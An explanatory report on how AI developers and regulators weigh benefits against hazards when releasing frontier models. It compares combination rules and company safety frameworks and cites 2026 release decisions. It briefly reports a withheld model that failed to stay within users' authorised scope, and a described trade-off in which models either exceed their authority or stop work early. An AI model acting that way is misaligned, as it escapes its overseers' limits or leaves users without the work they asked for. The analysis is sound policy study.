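# How benefits and hazards are combined in decisions to release frontier AI models

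## What a release decision weighs and what a combination rule is

A release decision is a developer's choice, after training an AI model, about who may use the model and under what safeguards. It rests on judgements of how much good the release would do and how much harm. A combination rule is whatever takes a person from these two judgements to one decision. The rule may be an explicit formula. Otherwise, it is visible only in which releases people approve and which they refuse.

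Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced existing models. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung take this definition from the British government in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) and point out that which models qualify changes as models improve. Their examples were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. By November 2026 the term covered OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

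Companies make most of these decisions themselves. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), leaves the final decision to the company's executive officers or their delegates. Governments have recently become involved too. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme under which US officials can vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The same month, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners the administration had approved, according to WPXI's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. OpenAI released the model publicly in July, after more testing and more meetings with officials, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout*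 (2026). A study of how people weigh a release could therefore examine safety reviewers, executives, regulators or outside experts.

### The options

Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API (an interface that lets other software call the model), downloadable, and fully open. Four options are enough for most purposes.

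In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone can run a copy. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) describes full openness as also publishing the source code, the training data and the rest of the documentation. In a general release, the developer keeps the weights, and the public, or any paying customer, uses the model through an app or an API. In a limited release, only users the developer has picked or vetted can use the model. If the developer holds the model back, nobody outside the company can use it.

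A developer can also move along this range over time. Google first gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity experts, planned to add further trusted partners, and opened it to paying subscribers in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. The reasons for going slowly are mostly practical. While the developer hosts every running copy, it can update or shut down all of them, but once others have downloaded the weights, it cannot recall them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) adds that a flaw surfacing among a few users is likely to do less damage than the same flaw in a more capable model later.

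Developers sometimes also withhold models. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, according to the company, it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the successor's release in November with stronger safeguards. At the end of that month, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

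Judgements of benefit and hazard apply to an option, which is a model together with its safeguards and permitted users. One trained model can give rise to several options. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, but Anthropic designed Fable for the public and lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos, which in June 2026 only certain "trusted" US organisations could use. Asking how hazardous "the model" is makes no sense without specifying which of these arrangements is meant. Amodei (2026) argues more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on safeguards, testing and the developer's willingness to hold a model back, so it is not a fixed probability of disaster, like a roll of dice. He runs Anthropic and so has a stake in that conclusion,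 but Fable and Mythos support the narrower point that risk depends on the safeguards around a model.

### Benefit, hazard and the two scores

Benefit is the good that an option would do, such as repairing software, speeding up research or getting ordinary work done faster. It is hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues report that shipping regulators borrowed a ratio from aviation to work out how much social benefit must offset one expected death, and used company revenue as the measure of benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out a good deal of the benefit, since a fundamental scientific advance may never add to anyone's revenue. A study also has to tell its evaluators which benefits to count, and whose, because an executive may be thinking of market share and of what a competitor will release next month, while a regulator presumably is not.

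Hazard is the harm side of the decision, covering what could go wrong, how likely it is and how severe it would be. The risk of a particular harm is its likelihood combined with its severity. Some risk-management standards define risk to include good outcomes as well as bad ones, which would count benefits twice in the decision. Here, as in safety standards, risk covers only harm.

Measuring hazard also requires a baseline. When a danger already exists, as cyberattacks do, Koessler and colleagues think it is usually preferable to count only the increase that the AI system causes. They admit the baseline is often unclear. It might be a world without any current AI, or a world that already contains competitors' models. The second choice lets each company use its competitors' recklessness to excuse its own.

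The two judgements must be on comparable scales before they can be combined. The benefit score, *b*, runs from 0 for the least beneficial option under consideration to 1 for the most beneficial. The safety score, *s*, runs from 0 for the most hazardous option to 1 for the safest. It equals 1 minus the hazard score, so a higher number is better on both scales. Both scores are relative positions, not probabilities. An *s* of 0.35 places an option about a third of the way from the most hazardous option considered to the safest; it does not mean a 35% chance that all goes well. Adding a far more dangerous option to the list means recalculating the safety scores of the existing options.

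A combination rule is a function that takes *b* and *s* and returns either one overall value or a decision. An additive rule takes a weighted sum of the two scores, and a multiplicative rule takes their product. A hard limit rejects every option whose hazard is above a fixed level, whatever its benefit. Each rule makes assumptions about what the scores mean, and the multiplicative rule in particular depends heavily on where each score's zero is set.

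### Multiplying likelihood by severity is a different matter

Analysts often compute a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $10 billion in damage then counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of $100 million, because the expected loss is $10 million either way. This multiplication involves only the harm. An analyst can then subtract the expected loss from the expected gain, as ordinary cost-benefit analysis does, and that is an additive rule. So a finding that evaluators multiply likelihood by severity doesn't show whether they multiply benefit by safety.

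Harm need not be measured as severity multiplied by likelihood. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the level of risk in safety standards as "some combination" of the two, which can take the form of a matrix of categories or a whole probability distribution. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit on accidents, which Koessler and colleagues cite, allows an accident with 10 deaths a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, but an accident with 100 deaths only 1 in 10 million. The expected deaths it tolerates fall from 0.0001 to 0.00001 a year, so the rule gives large accidents more weight than simple multiplication would.

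Most frontier models could also cause several kinds of harm (help with weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination, the erosion of trust), and someone has to combine these into one hazard score. Ziosi and colleagues find this step underdeveloped. They leave open whether to take a weighted sum of the separate risks or to treat the whole model as unacceptable if any single risk is. The same choice between adding and hard limits therefore arises within the hazard score, before benefit is considered, and an evaluator may choose differently there than when later weighing benefit against hazard.

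### One capability can raise benefit and hazard together

Skill at finding flaws in software helps both the people who repair programs and the people who break into them. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol, it said the model was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, but it did not claim that a model could have one ability without the other. Benefit and hazard will therefore tend to rise together across a set of models.

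Benefit and hazard may well be correlated across models, but such a plot cannot show whether they interact in a release decision, because that depends on the combination rule used by the person judging the models. Suppose an upgrade to a model's coding skill moves it from *b* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.6 to *b* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.5. An evaluator who adds the two with equal weights is indifferent, because the score is 0.60 before and after. An evaluator who multiplies them likes the upgraded model slightly less, because the score falls from 0.36 to 0.35. To find out which rule someone follows, one has to ask how much a given gain in benefit is worth to them at a low hazard and at a high one, because data about the models alone cannot reveal it.

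### An invented case

Take an imaginary frontier model and three options for it. The scores are made up for the purpose.

| Option | *b* | *s* | Sum with equal weights | Product | Meets a hard limit of *s* ≥ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 1.00 | 0.35 | **0.675** | 0.35 | no |
| Limited release | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 | **0.41** | no |
| Hold | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | **yes** |

None of the three options scores 0 for safety, because 0 represents something worse than any of them, such as publishing the weights with no safeguards.

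The three rules lead to different decisions on the same facts. With equal-weight adding, general release scores highest by a narrow margin, at 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.675. With multiplying, limited release scores highest. The hard limit rules out every option except holding.

Adding and multiplying rank general and limited release differently because adding compares absolute changes, while multiplying compares proportional ones. Moving from general to limited release lowers benefit from 1.00 to 0.55 and raises safety from 0.35 to 0.75. With equal weights, the sum falls slightly, by 0.025, because the weighted loss in benefit (0.225) exceeds the weighted gain in safety (0.20). The product rises by about 18%, because safety more than doubles while benefit falls to 55% of its earlier value. Holding the model scores worst under multiplication because its benefit is zero, which makes the product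 zero even with perfect safety.

These verdicts depend on the weights as well as the form of the rule. If an additive evaluator puts less than about 0.47 of the total weight on benefit, limited release ranks above general release, and below about 0.31 holding ranks first. A single choice of limited release therefore does not show whether an evaluator is multiplying benefit and safety or adding them with somewhat more weight on safety.

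The hard limit is odd in another way. It leaves a single option here only because 0.9 is strict; at 0.7 both limited release and holding would pass, and some further rule would have to choose between them. Benefit seems to play no part in it, but Koessler and colleagues draw a useful distinction on this point. Guidance that tells people to disregard benefits above the limit applies, as they read it, to the moment of using the limit. When somebody sets the limit, benefits should count, and larger benefits can justify a laxer one. A person who applies a limit of 0.9 without a thought for benefit may be carrying out a trade-off that someone else made earlier. (Developers mostly state such limits as capability thresholds, that is, in terms of what a model is able to do.)

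Holding's score of *s* = 1 means only that it is the safest of the options considered. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, where outsiders see little of how the companies make decisions. A company that holds a model back but uses it heavily for its own research may deserve a score below 1.

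### Two questions about the rule

People can disagree about a release even if they use the same combination rule. In June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them. WPXI reports that Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and saw no risks beyond those that other public models already posed. Stamos and the officials may apply the same rule, but they appear to disagree about the hazard score, and quite possibly about the baseline used to set it.

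Once the scores are fixed, one can ask which rule evaluators use to combine them and which rule they should use. The first question is descriptive and can be answered with evidence about evaluators' judgements. The second is normative and requires argument about what people owe each other and who is entitled to impose a danger on whom. Koessler and colleagues observe that any choice of criterion for acceptable risk may reflect an ethical viewpoint, which people rarely make explicit. They also hold that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits, since much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

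How reviewers combine benefits and hazards is a separate question from how they should. Even if every safety reviewer in the industry multiplied the two, multiplying could still be a mistake, or a habit that suits their employers. And even if hard limits are justified, reviewers may not keep to them when a valuable release is at stake. It is still worth finding out which rule reviewers use, because companies already settle these trade-offs implicitly each time they release a model, and nobody can criticise or defend a rule without knowing what it is. No published study appears to have estimated the rule using data from the people who make frontier release decisions. The available evidence comes from decision theory, the psychology of judgement, and surveys about AI and about drug regulation.

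## What developers and regulators say about weighing benefits against hazards

A study has to start from what companies have written, because there are no data from the people who make their release decisions. The large American developers publish safety policies on how they will judge a new model's risks and who will decide whether to release it. None of the policies discussed here contains a formula for combining benefit and hazard, so a study has to infer the rule from their wording.

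Most of the developers' wording is close to a hard limit. They commit not to release a model until safeguards have reduced the danger to an acceptable level, and they mention benefits mainly as a reason for building the model at all. Anthropic is the clearest exception, because it now commits to explaining whether the benefits justify the risks. But developers don't define the decisive words ("acceptable", "sufficiently", "justified") numerically, so they could easily weigh benefits against risks when applying them without saying so.

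### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold sets a limit on acceptable harm. For instance, a developer might decide that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold is an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, that triggers a specified consequence if a model has it.

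Koessler and colleagues want companies to use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risks of a frontier model reliably. They advise companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds could play a more direct role in those decisions.

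A model's hazard depends on its safeguards as well as its capability. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer typically has to add safeguards and may then release it. The safety score *s* for a given option should measure the residual risk, which is the danger that remains after the safeguards. A capability threshold would be a hard limit on release only if the developer refused to release any model above it, however good the safeguards, and none of the policies below requires that.

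A capability threshold can also change while the tolerance for risk behind it stays the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) needs limits on how smart it can get relative to people, and that these limits can rise as confidence in safety measures grows. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), the company would rather give up building superintelligent AI than risk losing control of humanity's future. That is a hard limit on risk, because no benefit could justify exceeding it. Better safeguards would let OpenAI build smarter systems without accepting more risk of losing control.

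### Anthropic asks whether benefits justify the risks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. In the introduction, Anthropic describes the policy as part of how it tries to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses each threat, then the overall risk, and then explains whether it believes "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits".

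"Exceed" is compatible with comparing benefits and costs by either difference or ratio. Benefits exceed costs exactly when benefit minus cost is above zero, and also exactly when benefit divided by cost is above one. Reviewers using either method would therefore approve the same releases and could differ only in how they rank them. If one release has a benefit of 10 and a cost of 5, and another has a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, the first has the larger difference (5 against 3) and the second has the larger ratio (4 against 2). "Justified" is even less specific, because it is also compatible with the view that nothing justifies a risk above a certain size.

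Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, which makes it harder to learn how it weighed benefits against risks for a single release. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must provide a separate analysis, but only of that model's risks. The explicit comparison with benefits may come months later and cover several similar models together.

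The policy also limits which hazards count in the comparison, but does not similarly limit the benefits. It deals only with catastrophic risks, and Anthropic handles other harms through its usage rules and other research. A reviewer could in principle count every hour of office work saved while leaving out harms such as discrimination or petty fraud.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were much closer to a hard limit. In the October 2024 changelog entry, Anthropic describes a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, no longer makes that commitment unconditionally. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The rewrite keeps the demanding standards as recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic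 says it cannot commit to following them alone.

In an appendix, Anthropic still sets conditions under which it would delay "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If competitors with such models all have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay if necessary.

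No function of *b* and *s* alone can express this rule, because whether the limit applies depends on the position of competitors. An evaluator who follows the rule could refuse a model in one hypothetical case and approve a model with identical scores in another. If the case descriptions do not mention competitors, evaluators will make their own assumptions about them, and the analyst will mistake the resulting differences for inconsistency.

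If Anthropic argues that its models add relatively little to a danger other companies already pose, it must analyse the benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier, including its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Evaluators who think Anthropic is unusually careful could defend counting its influence as a benefit, while others could consider this self-serving, and that disagreement alone could lead them to give the same model very different benefit scores.

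### OpenAI puts safeguards first

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability opens a route to such harm that has no ready precedent.

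OpenAI commits to not deploying a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For models with Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI presents benefits as motives, but they are not part of its release test. It introduces each of the three areas by describing the good it could do, such as "discoveries and cures" or the protection of vulnerable systems. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI expects some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from these same capabilities, and presents early investment in safeguards as the way to realize them. In the release test, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, judges whether safeguards are sufficient based on the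 model's capability, the associated risks, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the baseline risk from other companies' models.

Benefits could still affect the decision. The group aims to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating severe harm, which amounts to satisfying the limit first and then choosing the least disruptive way to do so. More importantly, the group only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk, and the board can reverse that decision. The framework doesn't stop an executive from considering benefits at that point. A study that recruited only safety reviewers might therefore find a hard limit and miss any weighing done above them.

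The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. This relaxes the required safeguards for reasons unrelated to the model's benefits, but an analyst who saw only the relaxed standard could easily attribute it to the model's usefulness.

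OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), this document explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules, and the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harm on a smaller scale than the Preparedness Framework does, including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

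The wording of OpenAI's framework is the closest to a pure hard limit in any of these documents. If residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures that sufficiently minimise the risk. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be deployed". Benefits play no part in the provisions on accepting and mitigating risk. However, "may" means only that a release is permissible, not that it is necessarily a good idea. OpenAI still has to choose among the permissible options, and the framework gives no rule for that choice.

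The limit is also less definite for some hazards than for others. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability in some detail for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory. For manipulation, it expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release. An evaluator told to apply the limit to manipulation would have to define most of it themselves.

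OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, gives a newer and more flexible test. It describes safety reviews before a model can advance from research to internal use and then to outside users. At each stage, reviewers ask whether the "combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment (roughly, its disposition to act as people intend), it relies more on isolation and monitoring. As access widens, it relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product. One protection can thus make up for weakness in another, but the stated test contains no allowance for trading safety against benefit.

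OpenAI does speak of weighing benefits against risks when it discusses where AI development should go next. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that the decision to proceed with AI systems that improve themselves without human direction should depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". Read literally, this makes human control a hard limit and then has the public weigh the benefits against the risks. That differs from OpenAI's written rule for its own releases, though it concerns a more consequential decision.

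### Meta, Google DeepMind and the European code

Under version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta records a planned model's "intended uses and anticipated benefits" along with its expected capabilities, computing needs and intended kind of release. It then compares all of this, including the benefits, with other models to find a reference class, a group of similar systems that helps it anticipate the new model's risks.

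Meta's stated test for the final release decision does not include benefits. Before release, Meta assesses how much the model, with its safeguards, would contribute to a catastrophic outcome involving chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk uses that assessment to decide whether to approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Both officers may well remember the benefits recorded months earlier, but Meta describes no step at which they compare those benefits with the risks. The framework sets out separate measures for a model that reaches the critical risk threshold if Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

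When Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, it spoke of weighing benefits against risks, because heavy safeguards can slow innovation and reduce access. Under the September 2025 version, the company makes a safety case before the external launch of any model that has reached a "critical capability level". A safety case is a structured argument that the developer has reduced the risks to a manageable level. This procedure therefore assesses risk, although the framework's general aim is to balance risks and benefits.

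The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks for a similar order of decision. Developers who sign it determine whether a model's systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable models) are acceptable, allowing a safety margin, and go ahead only if they are. A developer can meet this test without quantifying the model's benefits.

A margin for uncertainty makes it harder to infer from decisions how much hazard reviewers will accept. OpenAI gives the example of treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold when the company cannot rule that out. Suppose reviewers consider *s* = 0.7 acceptable but know their scores could be off by 0.1. They might approve only options that score 0.8 or higher. An outsider who saw only the scores and decisions would infer a limit of 0.8, which combines the reviewers' tolerance for hazard with their doubts about measurement.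 Hypothetical cases can separate the two by stating how certain the hazard is.

The policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Where benefits enter | Stated test | Does a hard limit come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | In the Risk Report, after the risk assessment | Do benefits justify the risks? | Only in some situations, depending on competitors |
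| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | As a motive for building safeguards | Do safeguards sufficiently minimise severe harm? | Yes, on risk after safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | In the introduction | Is residual risk acceptable, with a margin? | Yes |
| OpenAI, post of 18 November 2026 | Not in the stated test | Are combined protections sufficient for capability and access? | Yes, at each stage |
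| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | In planning, to find comparable models | What risk remains after safeguards? | Yes, in effect |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | As a general aim, stated in 2024 | Are risks down to a manageable level? | Yes, once a model reaches a critical capability level |
| EU Code of Practice | Not in the acceptance test | Are systemic risks acceptable, with a margin? | Yes |

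A "yes" in the last column describes the order of the stated steps. The people applying those steps may still consider benefits when deciding what counts as acceptable, and the phrase "sufficiently minimize" leaves room for them to do so. A reviewer might find safeguards sufficient for a model that could speed up drug discovery but insufficient, at the same residual risk, for one that writes slightly better advertisements. The limit would then vary with benefit, even though it would look fixed in the written policy.

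### Nobody measures benefit in the same way

Developers have built extensive procedures for judging hazards. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI prepares a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. These reports draw on automated tests, expert attempts to break the safeguards, and sometimes laboratory studies. The framework does not provide for a report on benefits. Anthropic promises a judgement about benefits but does not specify a unit, test or baseline for measuring them.

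Assessments of hazards are also imprecise. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. Its staff still had tests to debate, but there are often no comparable tests for benefits.

Participants at a 2025 expert convening in Oxford also wanted benefits to count in decisions about acceptable risk but found them hard to measure. If reviewers have numbers only for hazards, they may end up with something like a hard limit because they can apply it, whether or not they think it is the right rule. Executives may also use revenue forecasts, which they do have, in place of a measure of benefits. A study that gives evaluators a benefit score removes this difficulty, so its evaluators could trade off benefits against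 hazards more than decision-makers do in practice.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers also usually omit how they combine the separate risks, or leave it implicit. Comparing the combined risk with the benefits is a further step.

### What the companies did in 2026

Three decisions from 2026 give some idea of how the written rules work under pressure.

In April Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. The obvious worry about such a model is its skill at hacking, but version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic did not need a cyberattack threshold to restrict the model. In a note on version 3.1, which took effect the same month, the company explained that it remains free to pause development whenever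 it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require it. The policy is therefore not Anthropic's complete decision rule, and it does not contain the grounds for this major decision.

Developers can also consider benefit explicitly when they restrict access. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic proposed to vet partners who wanted its standard safeguards adjusted, judging them on their trustworthiness and "the beneficial nature of their use-case". A more beneficial use could therefore help a partner get weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not specify how the two criteria would be combined, so it is unclear whether great benefit could make up for middling trustworthiness or whether a partner had to pass on both.

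GPT-6 Astra was the first test of OpenAI's Critical threshold. In August the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused Astra activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release. Later that month, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023.

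OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold, and began releasing it within days. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

So a model can cross the Critical threshold and still reach the public. The limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and OpenAI met it by dividing one model into two options with different users and permissions. In the changelog of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. The model's underlying capability may have stayed the same, but the restrictions also removed some of its benefit, since a small company that wanted Astra's full help in defending its network could not get it.

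The third decision was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September. OpenAI later cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". This wording describes a hard limit, but one that blocks release only until the model improves. Delay loses only some of the benefit, and the amount depends on how long the repair takes.

OpenAI's head of safety systems described the underlying problem as a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and keeping it from being lazy. A model trained to be very careful about its authority may stop early and leave work unfinished, while a model trained to finish the job may exceed its authority. The remark describes which combinations of benefit and safety OpenAI's engineers could produce, but not how much diligence the company would give up for a little more restraint, which a combination rule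 would specify.

### Why one decision fits several rules

Holding back a new model still leaves some benefit if customers have the old one. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing GPT-6.1 would have scored *b* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.4, and that keeping only the existing GPT-6 Astra scored 0.7 on both.

With equal weights, the additive rule gives 0.65 for releasing the model and 0.70 for holding it. The product gives 0.36 and 0.49. A hard limit at *s* = 0.6 rules out releasing but allows holding. All three rules therefore lead to holding the model, and the additive rule does so for any weight on benefit below 0.6, which covers a wide range of attitudes to risk. The decision to hold is evidence that the evaluator did not add the scores with more than 60% of the weight on benefit, but only if these invented scores are right, and outsiders don't know the real ones.

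The restricted releases also don't show whether the developer applied a limit or weighed benefits against hazards. General access to Mythos Preview may have broken a limit that restricted access met, or Anthropic may have added up the gains and losses and found that restriction gave up little benefit for a large gain in safety. The same two explanations are possible for Astra's cyber functions. A single yes-or-no decision shows only that either the chosen option came out ahead or the others failed a test.

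OpenAI explained the GPT-6.1 decision by its safety standards and did not claim that the model's benefits were too small, which is some evidence that it applied a hard limit on hazard instead of weighing hazard against benefit. But a company whose published policies are written in terms of safeguards and acceptable risk has good reason to explain its decisions that way, even if its executives also considered expected sales. Telling the two apart would require other evidence, such as a decision by the same people to accept a level of hazard for a very useful model that they had refused for a less useful one.

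## The candidate rules and the assumptions behind each

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was consistent with an additive rule, a multiplicative rule and a hard limit. To tell such rules apart, an analyst needs the exact formula for each and the conditions an evaluator's preferences must meet for that formula to describe them. Decision analysts worked out much of this theory in the 1960s and 1970s. *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) surveys early applications to siting nuclear power stations, developing fisheries and transporting hazardous materials. The theory applies to any two attributes, which here can be the benefit score *b* and the safety score *s*.

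### Four formulas

| Rule | Overall value | Trade-off curves | Worth of moving *b* from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | w·b + (1 − w)·s | Parallel straight lines | w, at every level of safety |
| Simple product | b·s | Curves that bow towards the point where both scores are 0 | s |
| Multilinear | k_b·b + k_s·s + (1 − k_b − k_s)·b·s | Straight or bowed, depending on k_b + k_s | k_b + (1 − k_b − k_s)·s |
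| Hard limit | Reject if s is below a fixed level; otherwise use another rule | A cut-off, with the other rule's curves above it | Nothing below the limit |

A trade-off curve joins all the combinations of benefit and safety that an evaluator finds equally good. Under the additive rule with equal weights, a 0.1 gain in safety always makes up for a 0.1 loss of benefit. Under the simple product, the gain needed depends on the starting point. An option with *b* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.4 has a value of 0.32, and if its benefit falls by 0.1, about 0.06 more safety makes up for the loss. An option with *b* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.8 has the same value, but to make up for the same loss it would need a safety score of 1.07, which is above the top of the scale.

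In the multilinear rule, k_b is the value of an option with the highest benefit and the lowest safety, and k_s is the value of an option with the lowest benefit and the highest safety. An option with the highest benefit and the highest safety has a value of 1, so the coefficient on the product term, called the interaction, is 1 − k_b − k_s. Raising benefit from its lowest to its highest level adds k_b to an option's value when safety is at its lowest, and k_b plus the interaction when safety is at its highest.

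The additive rule is the case where k_b and k_s sum to 1. The simple product is the case where both are 0.

### What an evaluator's preferences must be like

Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1993), a textbook first published in 1976, is the standard source for these conditions. The approach, which Panchal's *Multi-attribute Utility Theory* summarises for engineering students, is to start from general assumptions about someone's preferences and derive the formula from them. Most of the assumptions concern lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes but known probabilities.

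**Preferential independence** means that the trade-off between two attributes does not depend on the level of any others. If competitors' behaviour is a third attribute alongside benefit and safety, an evaluator must trade benefit for safety at the same rate whatever competitors have released. Anthropic's limit breaks this condition because it depends on what competitors do.

*Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* starts from the result that some additive formula reproduces an evaluator's ranking if there are at least three attributes and the trade-off between any two does not depend on the levels of the others. The formula may add the logarithms of the scores rather than the scores themselves, and log *b* + log *s* ranks options exactly as *b* × *s* does when both scores are above zero. So a ranking of outcomes known for certain shows that an evaluator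 multiplies only if the analyst has already fixed what equal steps on each scale mean.

With only two attributes, benefit and safety, there is no third to hold fixed, so the condition requires little more than that an increase in either one is an improvement at every level of the other. Adding the scores and multiplying them both meet this requirement when the scores are above zero.

**Mutual utility independence** is more demanding. In *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, Keeney (1971) calls one attribute utility independent of another if a person's preferences among lotteries on the first don't depend on the level at which the second is fixed. Suppose that, with safety fixed at 0.9, an evaluator finds a certain benefit of 0.5 as good as an even chance of *b* = 0 or *b* = 1. Benefit is utility independent of safety if the evaluator would still choose 0.5 with safety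 fixed at 0.2 or any other level, and if the same holds for all other lotteries on benefit. The condition is mutual if safety is also utility independent of benefit.

Real evaluators could violate this assumption. Someone might accept a gamble on an uncertain benefit from a safe model but insist on a definite benefit from a dangerous one. Their answer would then fall from 0.5 to perhaps 0.3 as the hazard rose, and the multilinear formula would not describe their preferences.

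Keeney's derivation of the formula is short. Write u(b, s) for the utility of an option, a number that measures how good it is to the evaluator, and set u(0, 0) = 0. If benefit is utility independent of safety, changing the safety score can only stretch or shift the utility curve for benefit:

u(b, s) = f(s)·u(b, 0) + u(0, s)

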